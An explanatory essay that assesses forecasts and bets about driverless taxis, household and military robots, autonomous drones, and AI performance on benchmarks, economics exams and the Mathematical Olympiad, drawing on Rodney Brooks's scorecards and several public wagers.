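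Brooks counts three groups of people who support each Waymo. Passengers can call customer agents from inside the car. Remote staff can send the car instructions, such as to ignore a missing green light during a power cut, or to give up on a right turn and turn left instead. Gig workers, who find the jobs through an app called Honk, are paid around $20 a time to go out and fix problems such as a door that a passenger left open. Only the staff who send instructions have much to do with whether the car drives itself, while the other two groups affect what the service costs.

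Brooks's best argument is about cost, because the point of a driverless taxi is to save a driver's wages. Suppose a taxi averages 12 miles an hour and needs 30 seconds of a worker's help every five miles. It then needs 72 seconds of help an hour, so one worker can look after 50 cars. That number falls to ten if each car needs help every mile, and rises to 1,000 if each needs it every 100 miles.

Outsiders' estimates cover almost that whole range, but none of their figures comes from Waymo. Brooks reported in January 2025 that cars needed help every one to two miles, and a year later that people believed it was every few miles. In an online discussion of his scorecard, also titled *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), a commenter had heard from friends that cars went more than 100 miles before needing help.

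The same arithmetic helps to explain why stationary Waymos blocked junctions in San Francisco on the evening of 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of the city. The company eventually suspended the service. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person. By the first assumption above, 20 workers would be plenty for 1,000 cars on a normal day. But if every car requested confirmation at once, the last would wait 25 minutes.

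Brooks quotes Waymo's explanation that its cars had got through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but that a spike in requests had created a backlog. Waymo said it would give the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively. Brooks takes the episode as proof that the cars need a lot of human help. It does show that Waymo did not have enough staff for a citywide emergency. But the requests were for confirmation, under rules Waymo had set when its fleet was small, so the episode doesn't show how often a car would have gone wrong without an answer.

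SAE's standard contradicts Brooks's claim that remote help is not what Level 4 promises. The 2021 edition distinguishes remote driving, in which a distant person steers or brakes, from remote assistance, in which a distant person gives a stuck vehicle information or advice. A Level 4 system can receive remote assistance as long as it still does all of the driving itself. Waymo's cars meet that condition, at least as Brooks describes them.

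His earlier statements partly support the idea that remote staff might disqualify a service. He raised the issue before Waymo succeeded. In January 2019, more than five years before the San Francisco service opened to everyone, he wrote that "truly driverless" would mean no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". That definition rules out remote driving, though, and Waymo's remote staff give advice.

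Other statements by Brooks count against him. In his May 2019 blog post *AGI Has Been Delayed*, he listed what a Tesla would need to count as a "truly autonomous" taxi: no human safety driver, members of the public who choose the destination and pay, and regular streets shared with ordinary cars. Waymo's San Francisco service meets all these conditions. In January 2023 he called Cruise's taxis "truly driverless", but he changed his mind a year later, after Cruise admitted that people intervened a few percent of the time.

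Critics think Brooks is strict only when it suits him. In *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, an online discussion that calvinfo opened in January 2026, one reader accused him of "rules lawyering" and pointed out that Waymo had reported about 10,000 miles per disengagement in California in 2024. Another commenter, who claimed to have worked on such systems, replied that a disengagement is a full return to manual control, so the figure leaves out remote assistance. That is correct, and it means the figure doesn't show how often the cars need human help. But it doesn't answer the accusation, because Brooks has never said how rare remote help would have to be before he would call a car driverless. The commenter who had heard the 100-mile figure suspected that no number would satisfy him, and another suggested leaving the scoring to an independent forecasting site.

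Brooks gave the critics another argument in July 2026. He relaxed his rule for the forecast about 50 cities, letting remotely assisted taxis count, because he expected to be right anyway. But he kept the rule for the 2032 forecast, where relaxing it would have lost him a point.

Brooks has a better defence that he seldom uses. In 2018 he wrote that his milestones were "not about demonstrations, but about viable sustainable businesses", and that the real test would come when the owners of driverless taxis were making money. Waymo had revenue of about $350 million a year at the end of 2025, and it had raised $5.6 billion for its expansion that year, but it has not shown that it makes a profit. By that test, which Brooks set before anyone knew the result, the 2032 forecast is still open. But most people would take "a driverless taxi service in a major US city" to mean a service they could use,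 whether or not it made money, and by that reading he was wrong.

### Two scores for the same forecasts

The table scores Brooks's forecasts about driverless vehicles twice, both times without his profit test. It leaves out his forecasts about flying cars and electric cars, and a few others that nobody can judge for decades.

| Forecast | No earlier than | Remote assistance counts as driverless | It does not count |
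|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway lane reserved for driverless cars | 2021 | Right | Right |
| Limited taxi service in one major city | 2022 | Right, narrowly | Right |
| Driverless package delivery in part of a major city | 2023 | Right, but disputable | Right |
| Profitable garage where cars park themselves | 2023 | Right | Right |
| Reserved lane where cars communicate and drive close together at high speed | 2024 | Right | Right |
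| Limited taxi services in ten major cities | 2025 | Right | Right |
| Large part of a major city closed to human drivers | 2027 | Almost certainly right | Almost certainly right |
| Limited taxi services in 50 cities | 2028 | Almost certainly right | Almost certainly right |
| Taxi service with arbitrary stops in one major city | 2032 | Wrong by about eight years | Open |
| Taxi services on every street of two old neighbourhoods | 2035 | Open | Open |

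Brooks has six forecasts right and, if remote assistance counts, one wrong. The two forecasts he called early bring the number right to eight.

Two of the results depend on reading the forecasts narrowly. Waymo opened its service in the Phoenix suburbs to the public in October 2020, so the forecast for 2022 holds only because Brooks didn't count Chandler as a major city, which seems fair. In 2021 the delivery company Nuro began using vehicles with nobody inside to take pizzas to customers in one district of Houston. That would count against Brooks only if his forecast about package delivery covered pizza and a trial qualified as a business.

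Brooks's score of six out of seven is less impressive than it sounds, because "no earlier than" forecasts are easy to get right and several of these were about things that hardly anyone tried to build. Nobody opened a freeway lane for driverless cars in 2020 because nobody was working on one. Brooks has since regraded that forecast as too optimistic. He also predicted that some major city would close a large area to human drivers by 2031, and now considers that date "in grave danger". The forecast about arbitrary stops is more informative, because several companies were spending billions of dollars trying to offer them, and one succeeded earlier than he had predicted.

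### What the industry promised

For years Brooks has shown audiences a slide of 20 predictions about driverless cars, most of them from executives, which he copied from a web page on 27 March 2017. Eighteen of them named 2025 or an earlier year. In January 2026 he wrote that none of the eighteen had come true, either on time or late.

The original wording of the companies' promises matters as much as the wording of his own forecasts. Driverless Future's *Autonomous car forecasts* appears to be the page he used, since it contains the promises by Ford, Daimler and Jaguar Land Rover that he mentions. Some of the forecasts on the page clearly failed, while others are vague enough for an optimist to defend.

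| Who and when | Promise or prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, 2013 | Cars that drive themselves in city traffic, on sale to consumers by 2020 | Failed |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2014 | Fully autonomous cars within ten years | Failed |
| Toyota, 2015 | First models capable of autonomous highway driving by 2020 | Late: its 2021 system needed a driver to supervise |
| US transport secretary, 2015 | Driverless cars in use all over the world within ten years | In use in some American and Chinese cities, but not all over the world |
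| General Motors, 2016 | Most of the industry expects self-driving cars on the road by 2020 or sooner | Arguably correct |
| Ford, 2016 | Cars with no steering wheel or pedals, for taxi fleets, by 2021 | Failed |
| nuTonomy, 2016 | Commercial taxi service in Singapore by 2018 and in ten cities by 2020 | Failed |

The General Motors entry fits Brooks's claim least well, because the company's head of foresight said only that self-driving cars would be "on the road". When Brooks published his own forecasts on 1 January 2018, he mentioned that Waymo had been running unoccupied cars on public roads in Phoenix for a few weeks. If the General Motors entry is one of his eighteen, "none" is an exaggeration.

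The specific promises failed, some of them badly. nuTonomy, an MIT spin-out, hoped to have 100 self-driving taxis in Singapore by 2018, according to the World Economic Forum's *The world’s first ‘self-driving’ cab service hits the streets of Singapore* (2016). The cars in its trial carried an engineer and a back-up driver. Fortune (2016) reported that Ford planned to reach its target by enlarging its Silicon Valley laboratory and by investing in or buying start-ups. Ford invested in a company called Argo, which it and Volkswagen closed in 2022 after spending $3.6 billion.

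The eighteen failures are less damning than they look because they were not independent. The executives were watching the same demonstrations and competing for the same investors, and a company that admitted it needed fifteen years would have looked as if it were behind its rivals.

If San Francisco in June 2024 counts as the arrival of driverless taxis, Ford and nuTonomy forecast it more accurately than Brooks did, although neither company kept its own promise. Ford's date of 2021 was about three years too early and nuTonomy's date of 2018 about six, while Brooks's was more than seven years too late. For private cars, Brooks has done better than Nissan, whose date passed almost six years ago. No dealer yet sells families a car that needs no driver.

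### Other experts' dates

Brooks's clearest win over an optimist came from a forecast with precise terms. In April 2019 Musk said that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Brooks replied that there would be no truly autonomous Tesla taxis on 31 December 2020, and set out three conditions for counting one. The investor Kai-Fu Lee joked that he would eat any that appeared, and Brooks agreed to join him. No Tesla taxi met the conditions on that date.

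In the same post Brooks relied on Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving car project and then founded a rival company, Aurora. Urmson had said that driverless cars would join the roads gradually "over the next 30 to 50 years". Brooks took this as a forecast of Level 5 and concluded that human-level AI must be even further away. A reader then posted longer quotations from interviews in which Urmson said he expected small deployments within five years, followed by decades of expansion. In one interview he predicted tens of thousands of vehicles over those five years.

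Urmson correctly predicted small deployments, as driverless taxis were running in Phoenix and San Francisco by the spring of 2024. But he was wrong about tens of thousands of cars, since Waymo still had fewer than 2,000 in August 2025. Brooks said flatly that there would not be tens of thousands of cars without safety drivers by 2021, and he was right. Someone who knew only the phrase "30 to 50 years" would have thought Urmson far more pessimistic about taxis than he was.

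Steven Shladover, who has researched automated driving at the University of California, Berkeley, for decades, was more careful to separate full automation from automation in restricted settings. He wrote in *Scientific American* in 2016 that cars able to drive themselves in every situation (Level 5) would not arrive until 2075, though they might come slightly sooner. He expected automation in restricted settings much earlier. Waymo's millions of rides have been in such settings, so they are not evidence against his date. A Level 5 car in 2029 would be evidence against it, and would also win Carmack his bet.

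## Have the sceptics been right about robots and drones?

The sceptics have been right so far about household robots. Nobody sells a machine that can help an old person out of bed or get around an ordinary cluttered house, and none of the dates Brooks gave for robots in 2018 has proved wrong. Sceptics did worse on military robots. An American defence analyst who doubted in 2000 that technology was about to transform war was right about tanks and ships but underestimated drones.

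### Brooks's dates for robots

Brooks published these forecasts alongside the ones about cars, and he grades them with the same colours.

| Forecast | No earlier than | Standing in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 (and by 2040, "I hope!") | Open |
| Robot that can get around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter: laboratory demonstration | 2026 | Right |
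| The same, as an expensive product | 2030 | Open |
| The same, as an affordable product | 2035 | Open |
| Robot that gives the elderly physical help with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | Almost certainly right |
| Robot that carries a parcel from a vehicle to inside the front door: laboratory demonstration | 2025 | Right |
| The same, in regular use | 2028 | Almost certainly right |

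In July 2026 Brooks marked the two forecasts for 2028 correct, eighteen months early. He knows of no robot that can do even one of the tasks for the elderly repeatedly, and he now thinks the true date is much later than 2028. For parcels, the closest thing to a counterexample is a 2019 film by a carmaker and a robot company, in which a humanoid gets out of a van and carries a package up three steps. Brooks calls it "humanoid robot theater". The robot stopped at the doorstep, but his forecast requires it to go inside.

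He wrote in the same post that his 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots are "in real danger" because no laboratory has yet demonstrated one. He means that the dates now look too early, but he predicted the robots would arrive "no earlier than" those dates, so a delay makes his predictions more likely to be correct.

In March 2025 Brooks added a forecast for the following decade, that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". This is nearly impossible to settle, because Brooks says that robots' dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic. His colleague Benjie Holson has proposed a list of fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do, which would be much easier to judge. In one, the robot has to hang up a dress shirt that starts with a sleeve inside out, and in another it has to clean peanut butter off its own hand.

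### The argument from touch

Brooks explained his pessimism about hands in September 2025, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He was responding to companies such as Figure and Tesla, which plan to train humanoid robots on videos of people doing manual work. His argument runs as follows:

1. The case for humanoids is that they can take over manual jobs without anyone having to rearrange the work. For that they need hands about as good as a person's, and the companies agree.
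2. The companies hope to get there by end-to-end learning, in which software learns from huge amounts of data how to turn an input into the right output. This has worked for speech, images and language.
3. In all three cases, engineers first put the data into a suitable form, using what they knew about human senses and language. Speech software typically cuts sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and separates the frequencies, with methods that grew out of telephone engineering. Image software looks for the same patterns in every part of a picture, an arrangement inspired by the brains of cats and monkeys. Language models receive English as a sequence of words and word fragments, of which there are roughly 50,000.
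4. Nobody has done the equivalent for touch. People can record a sound or a picture and replay it elsewhere, but they have no way to record and replay what a hand feels.
5. Human dexterity depends on touch. A hand has about 17,000 pressure receptors, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger.
6. Videos of hands therefore leave out information that a robot would need.

Brooks also thinks the companies are teaching robots the wrong thing. Their software learns to go straight from sensor readings to the next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. He concludes that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

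His most vivid evidence is a pair of videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. She tries again with anaesthetised fingertips, fumbles repeatedly, and takes four times as long.

But she does light the match. If 28 seconds is good enough, the videos are evidence that a hand can do the job with very little touch. Brooks was inconsistent about speed, telling one reader that humanoids have to match human dexterity at human speed and another that he was not arguing about speed at all. The woman had also spent her life learning to use her hands with a sense of touch, and then had to manage without it. A reader commented that software trained from the start on other sensors might not have this problem. Brooks replied that he was only arguing against using ordinary colour cameras as the sole source of data,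 which is a much narrower claim than his title suggests.

Step 3 is weaker than it was ten years ago. Some speech recognisers now learn from the raw sound wave, and many image models have dropped most of the structure that engineers copied from animal brains. Language is also an awkward example for Brooks, who says himself that almost everyone expected a machine to need some experience of the world to use language well, and that language models managed without it. Another reader asked why dexterity should be different and gave a good answer. The internet supplied the text, but it has no comparable store of data about handling objects.

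The disagreement is mostly about whether data from cameras and practice can teach robots enough to make up for the missing sense. Brooks has a commercial interest in the answer because his company sells wheeled warehouse robots. Investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids will supposedly take over most jobs within two years.

### Chores in unfamiliar homes

The strongest evidence against Brooks's view comes from robots that have no sense of touch and only two fingers on each hand. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes software from Physical Intelligence, the company behind the folding tests of 2026. The software controls a wheeled robot with two arms, using only camera images and the positions of the robot's joints.

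Black and colleagues tested their software in three real homes that were not in its training data. The robots had to put items in a drawer, clothes in a laundry basket and dishes in a sink, and they attempted each task ten times in each home. The score was roughly the share of steps completed, so a robot that got half the dishes into the sink scored about 50%. The researchers report that the robots succeeded consistently at jobs lasting two to five minutes. During training, people had talked robots through chores one step at a time. In the tests, the robots got a single instruction, such as to put the dishes in the sink, and the software worked out the steps.

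A further experiment, in mock homes, tests Brooks's argument more directly. Black and colleagues trained versions of the software on data from between 3 and 104 locations, and performance generally improved with more locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained in the test homes. So for simple chores, ordinary data from enough homes largely solved the problem of working in unfamiliar ones. Only about 400 hours of the data came from wheeled robots doing housework, and most of the rest came from other robots and the web.

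The company ran these tests itself, and the chores were easy. Putting dishes in a sink is much easier than washing them, which a robot must do in a bet that the researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered in 2022 to people who expected human-level AI soon. The robots had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles. Sometimes an arm also blocked the camera's view of the spill it was supposed to wipe, whereas a person who couldn't see the spill would keep wiping by feel.

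Robots do worse on harder tasks. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) compares four systems on cleaning a dish, putting a sponge in a pot, unzipping a bag and folding shorts. The best, π0 (the predecessor of π0.5), succeeded about 72% of the time. Its success rate fell by about 14 percentage points with objects it had not seen before. Two of the others succeeded only about 13% of the time, even with familiar objects.

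A 72% success rate is impressive in a laboratory but would be frustrating in a kitchen. If a robot has to do five such tasks in a row and nobody corrects its mistakes, it will complete all five about 19% of the time. With new objects, for which the success rate is 58%, it will complete all five less than 7% of the time.

The 2026 folding results don't refute Brooks either, although Physical Intelligence's industrial arms folded T-shirts about as well as people steering the arms. In a passage that Brooks quotes, Holson explains that towels and T-shirts are unusually easy for robots to fold because the gripper only has to open and close, an error of one to three centimetres does no harm, and a camera can see whether the robot is holding the cloth.

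Companies that put robots in homes still rely on people to help the robots. Weave's staff correct its laundry robot remotely. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that humanoid companies' plans for customers' homes all involved a remote operator, and that every live demonstration of a humanoid handling objects had been under remote control. Even Weave's chief executive, Kaan Dogrusoz, said in late 2025 that humanoids were the right idea but the technology was not good enough, and two months later his company began shipping a stationary robot.

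### Which of his dates are at risk?

Brooks's forecast that an expensive home robot will go on sale no earlier than 2030 is the one most likely to fail. Black and colleagues published their results in April 2025, eight months before his earliest date for a laboratory demonstration. Those results don't count against him, because the robot has wheels and cannot climb steps, and it was tested in three homes rather than "just about any US home". But four-legged robots that climb stairs have been on sale since 2020. If a company combines that ability with software that works in unfamiliar rooms and sells the result at a high price before 2030, Brooks will be wrong. He still has a good chance of being right, since a little over three years is not long to turn separate demonstrations into a product.

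Brooks's forecast about hands is safer. He says that no one has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work, and π0.5 doesn't change that, but it suggests that useful household robots may not need such fingers. Brooks could turn out like David Levy, who correctly said that chess programs lacked understanding but wrongly thought they needed it to become champions.

The forecast about the elderly is the most likely to hold, because a robot that supports a person's weight has to be strong, and strong walking robots are dangerous. Brooks points out that if a robot doubles in every dimension, its mass increases eightfold. It also falls from twice the height, so it releases about sixteen times as much energy when it topples. He advises people to stay three metres away from a walking full-size humanoid. Makers have responded with lighter robots, but these are too weak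 to hold a person up.

One commenter, who appears to work for the humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics, called a 24-month plan for a robot that can safely work beside people in factories "conservative". Counting from the essay, the 24 months would end in about September 2027. Brooks advised him not to expect the robot that soon.

Optimists have made far bolder claims than Brooks's critics need to make their case. One chief executive whom Brooks cites predicted that 10% of American households (about 13 million) would have humanoid robots by 2030.

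### What military forecasters expected by 2020

Armies plan decades ahead, so their forecasters provide a longer record than Brooks does. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with at least four scores for each forecast. Kott and Perconti, who both worked at the Army's research laboratory, then settled the disagreements.

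A forecast counted as true if a system in any country had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. In this report's terms, the forecasts were about capability, with only a minimal requirement for deployment.

The 81 forecasts scored 0.76 on average. Those about information, such as sensors and communications, averaged 0.87, while those about physical things, such as weapons and vehicles, averaged 0.65. Fifteen forecasts scored below 0.5. Only five of the 81 predicted that something would not exist, so at least ten of the fifteen were too optimistic. This fits Brooks's view that physical machines take longer than people expect.

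Robots were an exception. Eight scientists assessed the forecast of an unmanned tank, gun or mortar and gave it an average score of 0.84, while nine gave the forecast of a robotic scout vehicle 0.89. But Kott and Perconti worded the second forecast as "robotic (unmanned?)", and a vehicle that a soldier steers by remote control is also unmanned. As with Waymo, the result depends on how much a remote human is allowed to do.

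The overall score is flattering for other reasons. Kott and Perconti deleted the forecasters' caveats and did not count technologies that nobody had predicted, which they admit is a serious gap. They cite an earlier assessment by Fye and colleagues in which only 14% of long-range forecasts succeeded. That assessment required the date to be roughly right, so a 20-year forecast had to come true between years 14 and 26. Kott and Perconti accepted any predicted technology that existed by 2020, even if it had arrived in 2003.

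One of their five sources was a book by Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, who wrote it in 2000 to challenge the popular idea that a revolution in warfare was imminent. He sorted 29 technologies by how much he expected them to improve by 2020. "Moderate" meant up to a couple of tens of percent, "high" meant 50 to 100%, and "revolutionary" meant that armed forces would be able to do important things they could not even attempt before. O'Hanlon (2018), in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, graded himself:

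| Forecast in 2000 | Technologies | Unchanged in 2018 | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 8 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Moderate | 19 | 17 | 2 | 0 |

He got 19 of the 29 right by his own marking, and seven of his ten errors were too optimistic, so if anything his scepticism did not go far enough. But the one technology he raised from "high" to "revolutionary" was robotics, and a count of hits and misses doesn't show how much that error mattered.

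O'Hanlon gives two reasons why he underestimated drones. He had examined technologies one at a time, so he missed what would happen when small computers, sensors and aircraft were combined. He also could not have known about the attacks of September 2001, after which the US military badly wanted aircraft that could search for people and kill them without risking a pilot. Robots may surprise Brooks in a similar way, since cameras, grippers, legs and language models are all improving separately and could be combined.

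In 2018 O'Hanlon still considered drones important but "niche", because they had generally not displaced older weapons. The war in Ukraine has made that view look dated, with Ukrainian officials attributing most Russian casualties to drones by 2025. But his forecast ran only to 2020, and he had warned that the next two decades might be more revolutionary than the last two.

### How much do drones do by themselves?

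Most of the change O'Hanlon described came from remote piloting. A person watches live video from the aircraft, steers it and decides when to fire. Many of the small attack drones in Ukraine work this way too, and some trail an optical fibre so the enemy cannot jam the pilot's signal.

By 2024 Ukrainian units were using drones that steer themselves for the last few hundred metres. The operator marks a target on the screen, and software then tracks it and guides the drone to it, even if the radio link fails. This is an advance in capability, but a human still chooses what to hit, and following a marked target is a much easier problem than telling a soldier from a farmer.

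Independent target selection, in which the machine finds and chooses the target, is older and less well documented. In the 1990s Israel's Harpy drone could already circle over an area and dive at any enemy radar it detected. A radar station can be identified by its signal, but people and vehicles are far harder to identify. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any of them had chosen its own target, and the manufacturer says that an operator has to make that choice.

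Someone who bet in 2000 that armed drones would not be in regular use by 2020 would have lost within a few years. A bet that no drone would choose its own targets by 2020 would have been lost from the start if radars counted as targets, because drones that could choose radars to attack already existed. If only people or vehicles counted, the two sides would probably still disagree about whether a drone had chosen such a target in Libya.

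## What happened to bets against AI in examinations, mathematics and general ability?

Sceptics have fared badly in bets against AI on written work. The economist Bryan Caplan gave AI six years to start getting A grades in his examinations, and it got one within three months. Two researchers conceded a bet about seven AI milestones more than two years before its deadline, although AI has not yet completed either of the physical tasks on their list. Two broader bets are still open, one until the end of 2027 and the other until the end of 2029. Their outcomes depend at least as much on the detailed terms as on how capable AI is.

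### Seven milestones

In April 2022 a writer on the forum LessWrong put the chance above 30% that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, called this strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) They bet that no more than one of these seven things would happen by the deadline:

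- **General knowledge.** An AI system scores above 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects.
- **Spending.** A laboratory trains a single model with more than 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or with computing that would cost $1 billion at cloud companies' prices.
- **School mathematics.** A system scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems for school pupils, without a calculator or any code.
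- **Programming.** A system solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in a benchmark called APPS at the first attempt.
- **Olympiad.** A system wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- **Dishes.** A robot loads a dishwasher, unloads it and stacks the dishes in a cabinet, with an error rate below 1% and in less than 120% of the time a person takes.
- **Driving.** Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles, counting the mistakes that a human driver steps in to prevent.

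They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026 and 3:1 in their favour for 1 January 2030. Tomás B., a forum member, took the 2026 bet at $500 a side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 bet, staking $1,500 against their $500. With $500 at stake on each bet, they needed a 50% chance of winning the 2026 bet (500/1,000) and a 25% chance of winning the 2030 bet (500/2,000) to break even.

Several readers objected that the 2030 odds didn't express much scepticism. Someone who thought there was a 70% chance of two or more milestones by 2030, which most people would call a belief in fast progress, would still profit on average from Barnett and Besiroglu's side of the bet. Barnett said he expected to lose the 2030 bet, but replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI and that there was a huge gap between good benchmark scores and a transformed economy. That position is consistent, but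 it makes the bet a poor test of his disagreement with the original post.

The terms were also unattractive to people who expected fast progress. Helm-Burger could make a 33% return in a little under eight years, or less than 4% a year, and someone who expected a catastrophe might not expect to live long enough to spend it. So the shortage of takers doesn't show that believers in fast progress were insincere.

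### Two early concessions

Barnett soon lost confidence. When he made the offer, the best published score on MATH was 6.9%. Within three months, Google's Minerva model had scored above 50%. Barnett, who had known the problems only from other people's descriptions and a few hand-picked examples, then downloaded them and found that many were routine. He also noticed that the 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2, a small and already outdated model. He cut his estimated chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. Those were his break-even probabilities, so by his own estimate both bets now had an expected value of zero.

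He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded on 23 December. Both paid, though nobody had yet shown that two of the milestones had been met.

Barnett also published an account of his mistakes. He had thought of 80% on MMLU as a high score, but random guessing gets 25%, and the trend pointed to more than 90% within a few years. The computing used in the largest training runs was doubling every six months, a rate that would reach his spending threshold before 2026. He now estimated that about 80% of the MATH problems needed no mathematical insight. The checks in APPS were so weak that incorrect programs could pass. He had meant the Tesla threshold to represent human-level driving but hadn't worked out what that was, and most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives. Only the dishwashing robot still looked like a good bet to him.

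In a comment quoted on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett wrote that anyone who had extended the existing trends would have expected him to lose the bet unless progress slowed a lot.

### The milestones in October 2026

| Milestone | Standing |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | Average passed in 2023; doubtful for every subject |
| Spending | Very probably happened, on cost |
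| School mathematics | Happened in 2024 |
| Programming | Ability almost certainly there; formal score uncertain |
| Olympiad | Happened in July 2025 |
| Dishes | Not shown |
| Driving | Not shown |

GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, but the bet requires more than 80% in each of the 57 subjects. That may be impossible to do honestly, because a model would lose marks for correct answers in virology, where researchers who rechecked the benchmark in 2024 found errors in 57% of the questions they examined.

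No known training run has come close to 10³⁰ operations. But at $3 an hour per chip, $1 billion pays for 100,000 chips for about four and a half months, and xAI built a cluster of that size in 2024. Companies seldom publish enough detail to prove how much of a cluster they used for one model.

OpenAI reported 94.8% for its o1 model on a 500-problem sample of MATH in September 2024. The bet's terms exclude models that had seen test questions in training, and readers disagreed about how often that had happened. One cited a study in which models did worse after researchers changed the numbers in the problems. Another replied that problem-setters choose convenient numbers, so changing them makes a problem harder for anyone. The Olympiad avoids the issue of models having seen the questions because its problems are new each year.

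An OpenAI system solved all twelve problems at the 2025 world finals of the main university programming contest. Those problems are harder than most in the APPS benchmark, but the bet's terms require a published APPS score, and researchers had largely moved on to newer benchmarks.

AI's successes in mathematics and the Olympiad were enough on their own for Barnett and Besiroglu to lose the 2026 bet. If no other successes count, the pair lost in July 2025, with less than six months to go, so the bet was closer than their concessions suggest.

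The criteria for both physical tasks remain unmet. Tesla has not published the error rate that the terms require, and the best robot system in the 2025 household tests succeeded 72% of the time, far below the required 99%. Barnett and Besiroglu also ruled out demonstration videos that came without failure rates.

Two readers made their own forecasts in 2022. One, who said he worked with smart robots, expected that by 2030 no robot would be able to do the dishes and no AI would have won the Olympiad gold or reached the high scores on MMLU, MATH or APPS. He has been right about robots so far but was badly wrong about mathematics. The other expected all seven milestones to be met by 2024 because he thought only a shortage of computing was holding AI back, and he was wrong too.

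### Caplan's economics examinations

Caplan had won every bet he had made on the future before he tried one on AI, according to The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023). In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D in his labour economics midterm, he bet against Barnett, who by then was working at the research group Epoch AI. Caplan, in *AI Bet!*, gives the terms:

- By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterm examinations to an AI system of Barnett's choice, which gets one attempt at each.
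- Caplan marks the answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins if the system gets an A or A− on at least five of the six.
- The stake is $500, which Barnett paid in advance.
- Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who can replace an unfair examination with an older one. If he throws out more than four, the bet is off.

Caplan argued from a base rate. He thought that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and that enthusiasm for AI looked like mass hysteria.

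GPT-4 came out two months later and scored 73 out of 100 when a reader gave it the same examination. Caplan says in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that this would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. He had expected a C in 2023, a B in 2026 and a mixture of As and Bs by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote.

GPT-4 earned its A partly through its knowledge of economists' writing. It got full marks on two questions about what Paul Krugman and Steven Landsburg had written, but only 3 out of 10 on a basic supply and demand problem about whether licensing car mechanics would raise their wages.

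Caplan first thought that his blog post containing the answers was in the training data, but friends assured him it was not. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett marked a separate attempt as strictly as he could and also gave it an A, though not by a huge margin. A new examination was a better check, since no model could have seen it. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan compares himself to doubting Thomas and reports that GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest in the class.

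He could still formally win until 2029. In March 2023 he gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning through luck. If GPT-4 would get an A on nine examinations in ten, its chance of at least five As out of six would be 6 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1 + 0.9⁶, or 89%, leaving him about 11%, in line with his estimate. Models have improved a great deal since then. Traders on the forecasting site Manifold gave him 7% in February 2025, and his chance now seems lower than that.

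Caplan's 95% base rate may have been sound, but it described how often technologies fail to live up to their promises, which depends mostly on deployment and impact, and he used it to bet on a capability. AI could get As on all his exams and still disappoint investors. A reader of his original post objected that anyone who relies on this base rate will be right about 95% of new technologies but will miss every important one until it is obvious.

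### Gold at the Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for school pupils. Contestants get three problems on each of two days, and each problem is worth seven points. About 8% of contestants win gold, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025).

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known researchers on AI risk, were looking for a disagreement that time would settle. They chose whether an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. The system had to exist before the contest took place and work within its time limits. Christiano, who had competed in 2008, raised his first estimate after looking up old problems and medal thresholds. His *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* gives his final probability as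 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that a system would solve the hardest problem in any of those years.

Yudkowsky and Christiano bet "epistemic credit" instead of money. Yudkowsky had put the chance of an AI winning gold at 16% and Christiano at 8%. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit, because he had given that outcome twice the probability. If not, Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% against Yudkowsky's 84%, a ratio of about 1.1.

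Unlike most sceptics, Christiano also wrote down in advance how he would change his mind if he lost. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a very sudden take-off from 30% to 50%.

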